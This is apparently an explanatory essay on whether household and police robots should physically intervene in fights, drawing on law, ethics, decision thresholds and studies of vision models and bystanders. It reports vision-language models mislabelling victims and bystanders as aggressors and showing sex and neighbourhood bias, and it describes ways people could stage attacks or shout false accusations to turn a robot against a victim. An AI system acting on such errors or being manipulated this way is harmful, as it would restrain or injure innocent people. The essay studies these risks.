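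According to the criminal law text *Spring Guns*, a trap gun can't distinguish an armed robber from a drunken neighbour who has come to the wrong house, and it can't judge how much force is necessary or whether a warning would be enough. A household robot could do some of this. It can tell someone to drop a knife, wait to see whether they do, and let go if they stop resisting. To that extent Joh's distinction is sound, and it will matter more as perception improves. But a robot can recognise a child, a knife and a raised arm and still be wrong about who attacked whom, and a company can't excuse that mistake on the grounds that a trap gun would harm the wrong person more often.

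Recent legislation makes it harder for companies to blame the machine. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defect claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Juries can also divide the blame. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami held Tesla a third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was reaching for his phone while the company's Autopilot system was on.

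Another approach is to require a human supervisor. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) compares the delivery-robot laws that five American states passed in 2017. All five required an operator to monitor the robot, and Ohio and Florida also required $100,000 of liability insurance. If there is an operator, the court can examine that person's beliefs, but someone watching several robots may not form any belief about a fight before it ends.

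These rules mostly determine who pays. None of them clearly answers whether a robot's force against an attacker was justified in the first place.

### Asaro and the Policing Project

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, thinks nobody should build robots to use violent force on people. Engineers normally try to reduce the harm their machines might do, but a robot that uses force has to harm people deliberately in some situations and never in others. Asaro (2016) calls this the "deadly design problem" in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*. He asks researchers to adopt a moratorium on designing such robots and to consider laws against them.

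His draft paper *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016) describes the difficulties in more detail. International standards permit police to use violent force only if it is necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury. The force must also be proportionate and directed at the right person, and the police must be accountable to the public for it. To meet the first condition, a designer needs a theory of what a threat looks like, and people disagree about that even when they watch the same video. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King, experts went through the footage frame by frame and argued that a movement of King's ankle showed he meant to get up and fight. A designer would have to choose between that reading and the more natural one, that his leg moved because it was hit. The software would also have to handle people who are deaf, delusional or having a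 seizure, and who may not respond to commands as expected.

Asaro writes about police robots, and some of his examples involve orders and arrests, which aren't a household robot's job. His argument about recognising threats still applies. Unlike a police officer, who usually knows at least which person is the suspect, a household robot would have to work that out too.

*Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* (MacIntosh, 2014) takes the opposite view. It defends automating law enforcement as well as war, partly because designers can build machines without human biases. Many frightened bystanders would treat a dark-skinned man in a fight differently from a white one, but in principle a robot could treat them the same. Asaro replies that designers have often failed at much easier tasks, such as making an automatic tap that responds to dark-skinned hands. Engineers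 can test a machine for bias thousands of times before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a bystander, but this only helps if someone runs the tests and acts on the results.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has proposed rules for the police in response to similar worries. It wants a moratorium on using robots to deploy force, including weapons that are meant not to kill. Officers could not use a robot in any way that is reasonably likely to injure someone, or to threaten anyone physically. Under a separate rule, a police robot should not deliberately touch people without their consent or block their way, except to protect the person concerned during a search and rescue operation or to keep people away from a hazard. Common Dreams (2022) published a stricter recommendation, which would bar police robots from even pushing or nudging a person.

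If these rules applied in the kitchen, the robot could not hold either person's wrist. Standing between them would block somebody's movement, so the robot probably could not do that either unless a knife in someone's hand counts as a hazard. The hazard exception seems to be meant for things like fires and chemical spills, and extending it to people who are fighting would undo much of the rule.

Some of the reasons behind the moratorium apply only to the police. The Policing Project cites weak oversight and officers' legal protection from liability, and it fears that officers will use force more readily against someone they see on a screen. A household robot's owner has no such immunity. But the project also warns about malfunctions and hackers. A gun can misfire, as Joh notes in a piece for Stanford CIS, but nobody can hack it. Malfunctions and hacking are at least as worrying in a private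 home, where nobody may check the robot's software for years.

A total ban would also rule out some useful acts. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, mentions a 2016 case in which the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. Taking a weapon can be much less dangerous than shooting the person who has it. The rules are more convincing as a default for machines whose makers have not shown that the machines can use force safely, which in 2026 includes every household robot on sale.

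### What an attacker gives up

The moral question is whether a machine may do what a human rescuer may. Philosophers who write about self-defence usually start with the attacker, because they need to explain why it can be right to break a strangler's arm when it would be wrong to break anyone else's.

In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that someone who is about to violate your right not to be killed thereby loses his own right not to be killed by you, even if he is not at fault. For example, you may kill a driver who is about to run you over because a villain drugged him, if nothing else will save you. Thomson thought that a third party could generally do the same on your behalf, because the permission comes from what the attacker would otherwise do to you.

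Jeff McMahan considers this too harsh on people who aren't responsible for the danger they pose. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), he argues that being morally responsible for an unjust threat makes a person liable to defensive harm, meaning that the harm would not wrong him. One of his examples is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but he chose to drive knowing that cars sometimes kill people, so he should bear the harm rather than the pedestrian. A man swinging a hammer in a psychotic episode made no comparable choice, so on McMahan's view he is not liable, and anyone who harms him needs another justification, such as preventing a much greater harm.

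Neither theory depends on who or what stops the attacker. A man who is strangling his wife has no more grounds to complain if a robot restrains him than if a neighbour does. The dispute between the theories affects what a robot should do mainly when the attacker is ill, confused or a child. On McMahan's view, the robot then has a reason to accept more damage to itself, and a greater risk of failing to stop the attack, before it resorts to hurting the attacker.

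A robot lacks one justification that people have for using force. In *Killing in Self-Defense* (2009), Jonathan Quong argues that a person may kill even an innocent attacker because each of us may give special weight to our own life. A robot has no life to weigh, so it needs another reason to use force when somebody attacks it. In *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms?* (2024), Retter argues that a rescue robot should be able to defend itself because the next casualty needs it, even though the robot has no interest in surviving. This is a reasonable argument when a patient's life depends on the robot, but it does not justify a $20,000 household robot hurting a man who is kicking it.

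### When rescue costs the rescuer nothing

Most people accept a duty to save a stranger when it is easy and safe. In *Mandatory Rescue Killings* (2007), Cécile Fabre argues that this duty can include killing an attacker when that is the only way to save an innocent victim, provided that the killing is permissible and the bystander can do it without undue sacrifice. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), Helen Frowe similarly argues that when it is permissible to harm one person to prevent a much greater harm to others, it is usually also required, unless it demands too great a sacrifice from the rescuer.

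Both arguments excuse a human bystander from stepping into a knife fight, because the bystander might be killed. German and French law recognise the same limit. Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, argue for robots that defend people partly on the grounds that a robot doesn't have this excuse. Attackers tend to pick weaker victims, often when no one else is around, but a cleaning or care robot might be there late at night. It would not be afraid, and its owner could repair or replace it.

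If Fabre and Frowe are right, many rescues that are optional when the rescuer would be in danger become required when the rescuer wouldn't be. But robots don't have duties in the ordinary sense, so the obligation would fall on the people who design, sell and own them. Those people could lose the price of the robot and owe damages if it hurts the wrong person. The price is a weak excuse for not intervening, since few people would forgive an owner who kept a robot out of a fatal beating to avoid minor damage to it. The risk of hurting the wrong person is a much better reason, because the harm would fall on somebody else.

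A robot's lack of fear also removes some excuses for using too much force. English and German law make allowances for frightened rescuers, but there is no reason to extend those allowances to a robot, or to the engineers who chose its settings in an office. An article in Duck of Minerva argues similarly that the operator of a police robot is out of danger and under no pressure to shoot first, and so has less excuse for using lethal force when tear gas would be enough.

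This makes the necessity requirement stricter for a machine. A person may have to hit first to avoid being injured by a punch, but a robot can take the punch, and it should try this and other milder means before it hurts anyone. It can also stand in front of the victim for a few more seconds while it works out what is happening, which might be fatal for a human. NEO can do this only to a limited extent, because it weighs 30 kilograms and can't protect anyone once it has been knocked over.

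Retter recommends several safeguards for battlefield robots that would also suit a household robot. The robot should be highly certain that an attack is unlawful before it intervenes, and it should be able to communicate and have non-lethal options to use first. It must also defend wounded enemies against its own army as readily as it defends its own army's wounded against the enemy, because the Geneva Conventions require equal care for both. Retter admits that an army may not want to buy such a machine. A household version would have to be willing to restrain the person who bought it.

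### Copied mistakes, punishment and reliance

Robots that run the same software can all make the same mistake. When Gerald Young punched a New York detective by mistake, his error affected only that one incident. Suppose that 100,000 household robots run the same software, that each sees one serious fight a year, and that they restrain the wrong person in 2 per cent of those fights. They would wrongly restrain 2,000 people a year, and the errors would probably not be random. If the software misclassifies the jerky movements of a seizure as aggression, it will do so in every home that has one of these robots. The company can correct every copy with one update, but only after enough people have been harmed for somebody to notice the pattern.

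Nobody can punish a robot. The threat of prison may make a human rescuer more cautious, and convicting him shows the person he hurt that the community takes the wrong seriously. Fines and damages can make a company careful, but they do less to satisfy a victim's sense of justice when nobody in the company meant to hurt anyone. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for how much force the robot may use, but a weaker reason to forbid force altogether, because people already accept cars and lifts, which can kill and can't be punished either.

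The most practical of these problems may be that people come to rely on the robot. The woman who pressed the button on the Knightscope robot in the park near Los Angeles expected it to get help. Someone who believes the robot in the hall will protect her may stay in a room she would otherwise have left, and neighbours who hear shouting may assume the machine is dealing with it. A robot that defends people nine times out of ten could therefore leave some of them worse off than if they had no robot. Its maker should at least say plainly what it can't do, and the robot should call for human help before it tries anything else.

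### Is standing by neutral?

A robot that stands still during a fight takes neither side, which lets the stronger person win if the two are unequal. This doesn't count against standing still if the stronger person is the defender, or if both people chose to fight. But attackers often pick people they can beat, so if the robots in every home followed a rule of never intervening, the rule would favour attackers on average, and they could learn to rely on it.

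Even for a machine, standing by isn't necessarily as bad as joining the attack. Most people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so that pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull him out. One common defence of this view is that people couldn't live their own lives if they had to prevent every harm they could. That doesn't apply to a robot, which has no plans of its own to give up. Another defence is that people have a strong claim against others not to be hurt or restrained without good cause. This still applies when the attacker is a robot, because a wrongly restrained victim has that claim against the robot's maker just as much as against a neighbour.

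A company that programs a robot to do nothing in a fight has made that decision in advance, so it can't describe the robot's inaction as a moment of hesitation. For the company, allowing harm is still different from doing harm, though some philosophers would say this decision makes them equivalent. A firm that sells a vacuum cleaner that can't call for help has not harmed a person who is attacked beside it. But if the firm has installed a working phone link and then blocked it during fights, it is withholding help that was already available.

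The distinction between doing and allowing also affects how sure a robot should be before it uses force. In a simplified version of the kitchen case, let *p* be the probability that the person with the knife is the aggressor. If they are, seizing their arm prevents a serious injury, but if they are the defender, it causes them an equally serious injury that they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a harm the robot causes counts *w* times as much as one it merely allows. The robot should then seize the arm only if *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). If the two kinds of harm count equally, the robot needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. This threshold rises to 80 per cent if causing harm is four times as bad as allowing it, and to 90 per cent if it is nine times as bad.

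Nobody can say exactly what *w* should be, and it also affects the calculation if a robot can hold a wrist without injuring it, because its mistakes then do less harm. Calling the emergency services requires far less certainty than grabbing someone, because a mistaken call usually does much less harm.

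## How can an agent tell who is attacking and who is defending?

To apply a threshold for *p*, a robot needs a way to estimate *p*. In the kitchen, it has a few seconds of video of two people shouting and no record of what happened before it came in. Software can often recognise that people are fighting, but it is much worse at working out who attacked whom, partly because the footage may not show it.

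An agent often arrives after a fight has started, since the noise may be what draws its attention. Like Gladstone Williams on his bus, it may have missed the events that explain the scene, and by then the defender may be the one throwing punches or holding the weapon. Other scenes only look like assault, such as brothers wrestling on the carpet, judo students throwing each other, or a nurse holding down a confused patient.

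### Spotting a fight

*What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) tested several systems on 799 clips from XD-Violence, a standard video collection. Each system had to decide whether a security operator would need to look at the clip. The best one, a single model that takes in picture and sound together, reached an F1 score of 0.968. (F1 combines the share of violent clips a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) The task is close to solved on this test, but the clips come mostly from films and online videos, and explosions and car crashes count as violence along with fights. The researchers told their two human annotators in advance to answer "No" for sport played under its rules, and allowed them to answer "Unsure" when they couldn't tell whether a fight was playful.

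Results on surveillance-style footage are lower. *Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 88 per cent accuracy on RWF-2000, a collection split evenly between fights and ordinary scenes. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) reports 86.75 per cent for LLaVA-7B used without special training. LLaVA-7B is a general vision-language model (one that handles images and text). Both systems were wrong about roughly one clip in eight.

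Detectors also tend to do badly in places they weren't trained on. Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, trained small detectors on one of three datasets and tested them on the other two. The detectors were up to 99.4 per cent accurate on new clips from the dataset they were trained on, but only 58 to 72 per cent accurate on the other two, where guessing would get about half right. Footage from a robot moving around a kitchen, with a table in the way, would differ from all three datasets.

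Sound helps people recognise violence more than it helps machines. Mokhtari and colleagues' annotators relied on sound or speech for 86 and 94 per cent of the clips they thought needed attention. An automatic sound tagger picked up a violence-related noise in 76 per cent of the shootings that annotators had heard, but in only 25 per cent of the fights and 11 per cent of the abuse. A robot in the next room that relied on such a tagger would miss most beatings.

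### Naming the aggressor

*A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models can tell who did what to whom. It contains 2,683 clips, mostly four to eight seconds long, and about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on the aggressor, the victim, the bystanders and the action. The best of 17 model set-ups answered 46.96 per cent correctly, while 34 people, who each answered five questions, scored 83.5 per cent. The models averaged 44 per cent on questions about a single fact, such as who the victim was, and 27 per cent when they had to pick out the whole event.

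For a robot, the kind of mistake matters more than the overall score. The models labelled 37 per cent of the victims and 32 per cent of the bystanders as aggressors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the models treat being close to the action, or conspicuous in it, as a sign of aggression. The models also mistook peaceful behaviour for aggression. When the researchers asked four of them whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate, one, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right about 89.8 per cent of the aggressive clips but only 40.9 per cent of the peaceful ones.

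Other models make the opposite mistake. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) found that untuned vision-language models tended to answer "Normal Video" when they were uncertain about surveillance footage. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will err on the side of caution, and has to measure both false alarms and missed violence.

These scores probably understate what the best systems can do. Most of the models Baker and colleagues tested were small and open, and the only closed commercial one was GPT-5.1, which scored 41.3 per cent. Newer models may do much better. Longer observation raised one model's score from 40.9 per cent with a single frame to 51.3 per cent with sixteen. Telling models to work out who was touching whom, and in which direction, raised the scores of five out of six, though only by a few points on average.

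A model could get a perfect score without being able to tell whose force was unlawful, which is what matters in law, because none of these datasets records that. When the annotators disagreed about roles, they decided by asking who had initiated the aggressive action and who had received it. The researchers' later instructions for the models give throwing a punch as an example of initiating. A woman who punches a man to make him let go of her throat could fit that description, especially if the clip starts after he grabbed her.

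### Errors by sex and race

Baker and colleagues' models correctly identified 51 per cent of female victims and 40 per cent of male victims. They identified male and female aggressors about equally well. In a fight between a man and a woman, software with this weakness would be more likely to overlook a man who was under attack.

It is better to leave sex out of the robot's estimate of who is attacking, even though this makes the estimate a little less certain. Some designers might want the robot to favour the woman when it has little other evidence, because men accounted for 76.5 per cent of American arrests for aggravated assault in 2019, according to FBI figures that Baker and colleagues cite. But that figure counts whom the police arrested across all kinds of aggravated assault, so it is a poor guide to who started a particular struggle between two people who live together. A robot that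 started from it would also disbelieve male victims in every home, and a violent woman could learn to count on that.

The evidence on race is less direct. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that vision-language models tended to attribute negative personality traits to people with darker skin, but did not test fights. For *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Jain, Calacci and Wilson showed 928 doorbell-camera videos to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models. The racial make-up of the neighbourhood affected whether the models recommended calling the police, even though the researchers never told them where the videos came from. The skin tone of the person in the video had no effect. Jain and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Fraser and Kiritchenko in which captions of Black men were more likely to include weapons that weren't there.

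These models are old, and newer ones may have different biases. In the kitchen case, a robot that wrongly sees a knife in someone's hand could misjudge who is attacking. One test is to film the same staged fight several times, with actors of different races and sexes in each role, and check whether the robot's answer changes.

### People disagree about the same video

Better perception would not settle every case, because people can disagree about the same footage. In 2001 police near Atlanta tried to stop Victor Harris for speeding, and he drove off. After a chase of about six minutes, Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car, and the crash left Harris paralysed. Harris sued, and in *Scott v. Harris* (2007) eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled against him, reasoning that the police video so discredited his account that no reasonable jury could believe it. The ninth,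 Justice Stevens, watched the same video and thought it supported Harris.

In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) showed the video to about 1,350 Americans, along with a list of facts that both sides accepted. Most viewers agreed with the court. 74 per cent thought Harris was more at fault than the police for the danger to the public, and about 75 per cent thought the danger justified deadly force. Black viewers, liberals and people on low incomes were more likely to side with Harris. On a six-point scale of agreement that deadly force was justified, white viewers averaged 4.55 and Black viewers 3.51.

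The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how different kinds of people would answer, such as "Ron", a wealthy, very conservative white man from Arizona, and "Linda", a liberal Black woman from Pennsylvania on a modest salary. An estimated 93 per cent of people like Ron and 67 per cent of people like Linda would agree that Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death. But 94 per cent of people like Ron would say that Harris was more at fault than the police, compared with 29 per cent of people like Linda. The two groups differ by 26 points on the danger and 65 points on the blame.

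Background explains only part of this disagreement, since all the characteristics that Kahan and colleagues measured accounted for at most 14 per cent of the variation in any one answer. Participants with similar backgrounds therefore often disagreed too. They had also watched six minutes of video in safety, and a robot in a kitchen would have far less time to watch.

This is a problem for anyone who trains a robot on labelled videos of fights, because people choose the labels. If the labellers all resemble Ron, the robot will learn Ron's view of blame, and it will score well on its tests because the same people wrote the answers. A company could instead recruit labellers with different backgrounds and record how they vote on each clip. The robot should be less certain about a clip that divides them three to one than about a clip on which they all agree.

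### Staged attacks and false cries for help

People may also try to fool the robot. Cooney and colleagues ask whether someone might fake an attack in front of a defender robot to make it act, or pretend to stop attacking and then start again. They also mention that criminals could feed a robot false signals, and that a real attack can be hard to tell from a joke or a skit. They raise these as problems for designers to solve and don't report any tests.

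The easiest way to trick the robot is to shout first. A man who is twisting his partner's arm can yell "Help, she's got a knife!" as easily as she can yell for help. If an aggressor is as likely to shout as a victim, the robot can infer from the shout that something is wrong, but not whose side to take. A more patient abuser could provoke his partner out of the camera's view so that the robot sees only her response. Two people could also stage a struggle so that the robot grabs the neighbour who rushes in to separate them.

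Victims can mislead a robot as well. Cooney and colleagues point out that someone who suffers domestic violence may refuse help for fear of what the attacker will do later. "We're fine, go away" is therefore weak evidence that everything is fine, especially if the other person can hear.

Designers can make lying less useful. If the robot restrains whomever the loudest person accuses, a liar can use it to overpower a victim. Only separating people helps a liar much less, though even a brief separation could stop a victim from reaching the door. The robot should therefore never restrain someone on accusations alone. Conduct that gives up an advantage, such as putting down the knife, deserves more weight, but the robot has to keep watching in case the person picks it up again.

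### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose A is holding the knife and B is struggling with A, so *p* is again the probability that A is the aggressor. The robot can back B, for example by holding A's arm, or it can try to separate them. Each result gets a score relative to doing nothing, which counts as zero. Backing B brings a benefit *b* if A is the aggressor and does harm *h* if A is the defender. Separating them brings a benefit *s*, whichever of them is the aggressor.

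On average, backing B is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*, and separation is worth *s*. Backing B is therefore better than separation only if

*p* > (*s* + *h*)/(*b* + *h*).

If *b* = 10, *h* = 20 and *s* = 4, helping the wrong person does twice as much harm as helping the right one does good, and the threshold is 24/30, or 0.8. If the robot can't separate the two people, *s* is zero and the threshold falls to 20/30, or about 0.67. That matches the earlier rule for seizing an arm, with a harm the robot causes counting twice as much as one it allows.

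Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrations. They are still useful for seeing what raises or lowers the threshold.

| Situation | *b* | *h* | *s* | Back B only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Separation is impossible | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A gentler hold makes mistakes less harmful | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Separation works almost as well as backing B | 10 | 20 | 8 | 0.93 |
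| The robot acts late, so backing B helps less | 6 | 20 | 4 | 0.92 |

If the same scores apply to backing A, the robot should back A only when *p* is below 0.2 in the starting case. When *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, it should separate the two, and many real fights fall in that range.

### The evidence in the kitchen

The robot might reasonably start with *p* at 0.5, because A could be holding the knife to attack or to defend. Suppose its vision software then labels A as the aggressor. In Baker and colleagues' tests, models gave that label to 37 per cent of victims. Even if the software never missed a real aggressor, the label would raise *p* only to 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Real software does miss some, so the true figure would be lower. At 0.73 the robot should separate A and B if it can, and could back B if it can't.

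Other evidence could raise *p* further. The strength of a clue depends on how much more often it occurs when A is the aggressor than when B is. Starting from 0.5, a clue that is three times as likely if A is the aggressor raises *p* to 0.75. A second clue that is twice as likely raises it to about 0.86, which is enough. This works only if the clues are independent. A's angry face and angry voice, for example, should count as little more than one clue.

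*p* should rise if the robot heard B begging A to put the knife down before the struggle began, or if B keeps trying to reach the door and A keeps pulling B back. It should fall if A is retreating with the knife held low while B follows. The robot can also get more evidence by telling both people to let go and step back, then watching who does. A defender may be afraid to let go first, so refusing doesn't prove guilt. A child who saw the fight start could help more than any of this, although a frightened child may say whatever one parent wants.

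Facts such as who bought the robot, who is shouting louder, and who is bigger should hardly change *p*. Size affects how much danger each person is in, but small people also attack larger ones, sometimes with knives.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula compares only two options, and both can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the robot is clumsy and would probably knock someone onto the blade if it tried to separate them, so *s* is −3. The threshold falls to 17/30, or about 0.57. At *p* = 0.6 the formula ranks backing B above separation, but backing B is worth −2 on average, while doing nothing is worth zero. The robot should then not intervene physically, though it can still speak or call for help. A light robot like NEO may often be in this position when there is a knife.

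The calculation also leaves out delay. Watching for longer usually makes the estimate of *p* more accurate, but the benefit of acting shrinks in the meantime. In the last row of the table, *b* has fallen from 10 to 6 and the threshold has risen to 0.92, so a robot that waits may need more certainty than before. If it waits until it is sure, it may not act until the stabbing has happened.

The formula also leaves out how the two people might react. A may panic when the robot grabs their arm, and B may use the moment to take the knife. A designer can try to build such reactions into *b*, *h* and *s*, but the robot still has to repeat the whole calculation as the struggle changes. If B gets the knife and goes after A, who is now trying to leave, the robot has to let go of A.

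## Does stepping in help, and do people want robots to do it?

The kitchen calculation used invented scores for the good a robot does by separating two people or backing one of them. To get real figures, researchers would have to compare fights where somebody steps in with similar fights where nobody does. They can't ethically stage real violence, so they rely on virtual reality, street cameras and laboratory scenes where nobody gets hurt. Much of the research on robots measures what people think of intervention, which is easier to study than whether it works.

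### Robots against a gunman

One experiment measured results, though for a school shooting rather than a brawl. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) asked 150 men from a university to play the gunman in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each man had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and staff as he could. Of the five groups of 30, one met no robots and the other four met two, one on each floor.

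In three groups, the robots raced to where software predicted the gunman would be five seconds later. In the fourth, they followed him from five metres away. Some robots had no special equipment, some had strobe lights and a siren to distract him, and some had those and also released a puff of smoke every second.

| What the robots did | Mean victims | Change from no robot | Share of gaze on a robot |
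|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 | | |
| Got in front of the gunman | 32.1 | −9% | 9.6% |
| Got in front, with lights and siren | 29.2 | −17% | 12.9% |
| Got in front, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | −47% | 10.1% |
| Followed behind, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | −30% | 3.5% |

The most intrusive robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6 per cent. That result is still statistically significant after McClurg and Wagner correct for the number of comparisons they made, which is necessary because making many comparisons raises the odds of a striking result by chance. Having any robot at all reduced the number of victims by 25.5 per cent on average, but that result narrowly misses significance after the correction (*p* = 0.057, when the usual limit is 0.05). Among the robots with smoke, getting in front seemed to work better than following, but that difference isn't significant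 even before the correction.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the smoke. Adding it to the lights and siren reduced the number of victims by 36 per cent, whereas the lights and siren alone made no clear difference. McClurg and Wagner suggest that the combination overloaded the men's senses and drew their attention away from their targets. But the smoke may simply have kept the men from seeing their targets, which fits the gaze figures at least as well. The men looked at the robots that released smoke slightly less than at the ones with only lights and a siren, yet shot far fewer people.

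A robot that only got in the way saved about three people out of 35, which could easily be chance. This is discouraging for stepping between people, but it may not apply to fistfights, where an attacker has to get around the robot and can't shoot past it as a gunman can.

It is also unclear where the comparison group came from. In one place the paper describes the men who met no robots as part of the experiment, and in another as coming from an earlier study. If they came from an earlier study, something other than the robots could explain part of the 46.6 per cent. The comparison between robots with and without smoke doesn't have this problem.

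The simulation also favoured the robots, which always knew where the gunman was, could move 30 per cent faster than he walked, and had sensors that never failed. A real attacker might learn to ignore the robots, or might destroy them. Real smoke might also slow down pupils looking for an exit, which McClurg and Wagner say they still need to study. They do cite earlier work in which men playing the gunman resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims.

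McClurg and Wagner imagine that an alarm or the emergency services would activate robots already working in the school, such as cleaning robots. By then, someone else would have identified the attacker. The experiment therefore shows what a robot might achieve when it already knows whom to obstruct, which the robot in the kitchen doesn't. Smoke would also be dangerous in the kitchen, because it would blind two people struggling over a knife.

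### What human bystanders do

Human bystanders have a worse reputation than they deserve. In 1964 newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour while a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and that none had helped. Later research has questioned that account, but the newspaper reports led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to run a series of experiments, in which they found that each person is less likely to help when other people are present. This is called the bystander effect.

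A victim mainly needs to know whether anyone will help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied this in *Would I be Helped?*, using 219 street-camera clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from animated arguments to grave violence, with about 16 bystanders on average. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of clips. An average of 3.76 people helped per clip, so roughly three-quarters of those present did nothing. Each extra bystander raised the odds of help by about 10 per cent. The likelihood of help did not differ clearly between the three cities, even though people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

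Earlier estimates were lower and varied widely. Philpot and colleagues cite one study of police files in which bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8 per cent of assaults, and another in which they intervened in 73.8 per cent. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) gives one reason to distrust such files. If bystanders calm a fight before anyone calls the police, the fight never enters the records.

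The 90.9 per cent figure counts attempts to help, whether or not they worked, and a calming gesture counts as much as dragging an attacker away. Everyone except the two original opponents counts as a bystander, so many of the helpers may have been friends of one side. The researchers left out robberies. Their cameras covered city centres and nightlife districts, so the figure doesn't measure how often people intervene in violence at home, where there may be no bystanders.

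These figures weaken the case for physical intervention by a delivery robot. On a busy street, several people would usually be trying to help already, and a machine of Dot's size could easily get in their way. The street footage suggests that someone usually steps in when violence happens in public, so the Genovese murder, which Cooney and colleagues use to open their argument for robot defenders, is probably not typical. Their argument is stronger for a deserted car park at four in the morning, or for a home.

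### What makes an intervention work

Interventions seem more likely to succeed when several bystanders take part. Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, describe earlier research on 42 British incidents, in which successful interventions tended to build up gradually and involve at least three bystanders. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, which reviews research based on digital recordings, also links success to larger groups whose members coordinate. For example, one person might hold back a friend while another talks to the friend's opponent and a third keeps the crowd away.

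A lone robot can't do all that. It could still take one of the jobs, such as lighting the scene or keeping a path clear for someone to leave, and leave physical restraint to people. Several robots running the same software might coordinate better than strangers do, but they would also make the same mistakes.

Helping also seems to be safer than people fear. In *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) found that people who intervene in public conflicts have a low risk of becoming victims themselves. The review mentions a study by Lindegaard and colleagues in which the danger of an incident did not affect how likely people were to intervene, which suggests that the low risk isn't just a result of people choosing safer fights.

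If human helpers are unlikely to get hurt in ordinary street disputes, sending a robot instead prevents few injuries. But an average across many kinds of conflict is a poor guide to the risk of stepping between two people when a knife is involved, where a robot's ability to take a blow could still matter a great deal.

People who step in can also make things worse. *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists*, a study of street-camera footage from Amsterdam, found that third parties tend to match the aggression of the person they are dealing with. A man who arrives to calm his friend down may end up shoving his friend's opponent. A robot could have an advantage here because it doesn't lose its temper, and its designers can limit its force however hard somebody pushes it. But being grabbed by a machine might frighten or enrage someone who would have tolerated a friend's hand on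 his shoulder.

A helper may still have work to do after a fight ends. *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights* uses Amsterdam footage from 2017, 2020 and 2023 to study how friendly contact eases tension at that stage. The cameras recorded no sound, so the footage shows gestures such as hugs but not what people said. That is a serious gap for designers, because a chatbot or a robot without arms can offer little besides speech.

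### Do people respond to robots?

A robot may be able to persuade other people to help. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes an experiment at Yale in which a participant, an actor posing as another participant and three small Cozmo robots built things with wooden blocks. Whenever one of the robots made a mistake, the actor abused it, at first calling it stupid and eventually throwing it across the table. The robot then showed a sad face and shut down for ten seconds. In some sessions the other two robots ignored this, and in others they turned towards it and looked sad.

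Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad, even though they did not report more empathy for the victim or think the treatment more abusive. One of the researchers' explanations is that the indifferent robots discouraged people from intervening by making it seem normal to do nothing.

If that explanation is right, a robot that does nothing during a fight can discourage the people around it from helping. The Knightscope robot that kept patrolling past a fight would be a particularly bad example. A robot that stopped, turned towards the fight and said "Someone needs help here" might prompt a person to act, and it wouldn't have to touch anyone.

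The Yale result may not apply to a real assault. The victim was a cute toy, the actor drew attention to the other robots' sadness, and nobody risked being punched. Even so, five participants who didn't intervene wrote that they felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the actor. A robot's expressions of sympathy are unlikely to overcome that reluctance when the attacker has a knife.

It is less clear that fighters would obey a robot that told them to stop. McClurg and Wagner review experiments on whether people comply with robots, and the findings conflict. In one, people obeyed a robot security guard more often when it seemed more human, but several others found no effect of human-like appearance. In one study, participants were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, but in another they complied more with a robot that had no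 authority. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and may not accept its authority to punish at all. These were laboratory tasks, and people in a fight are probably less willing to listen.

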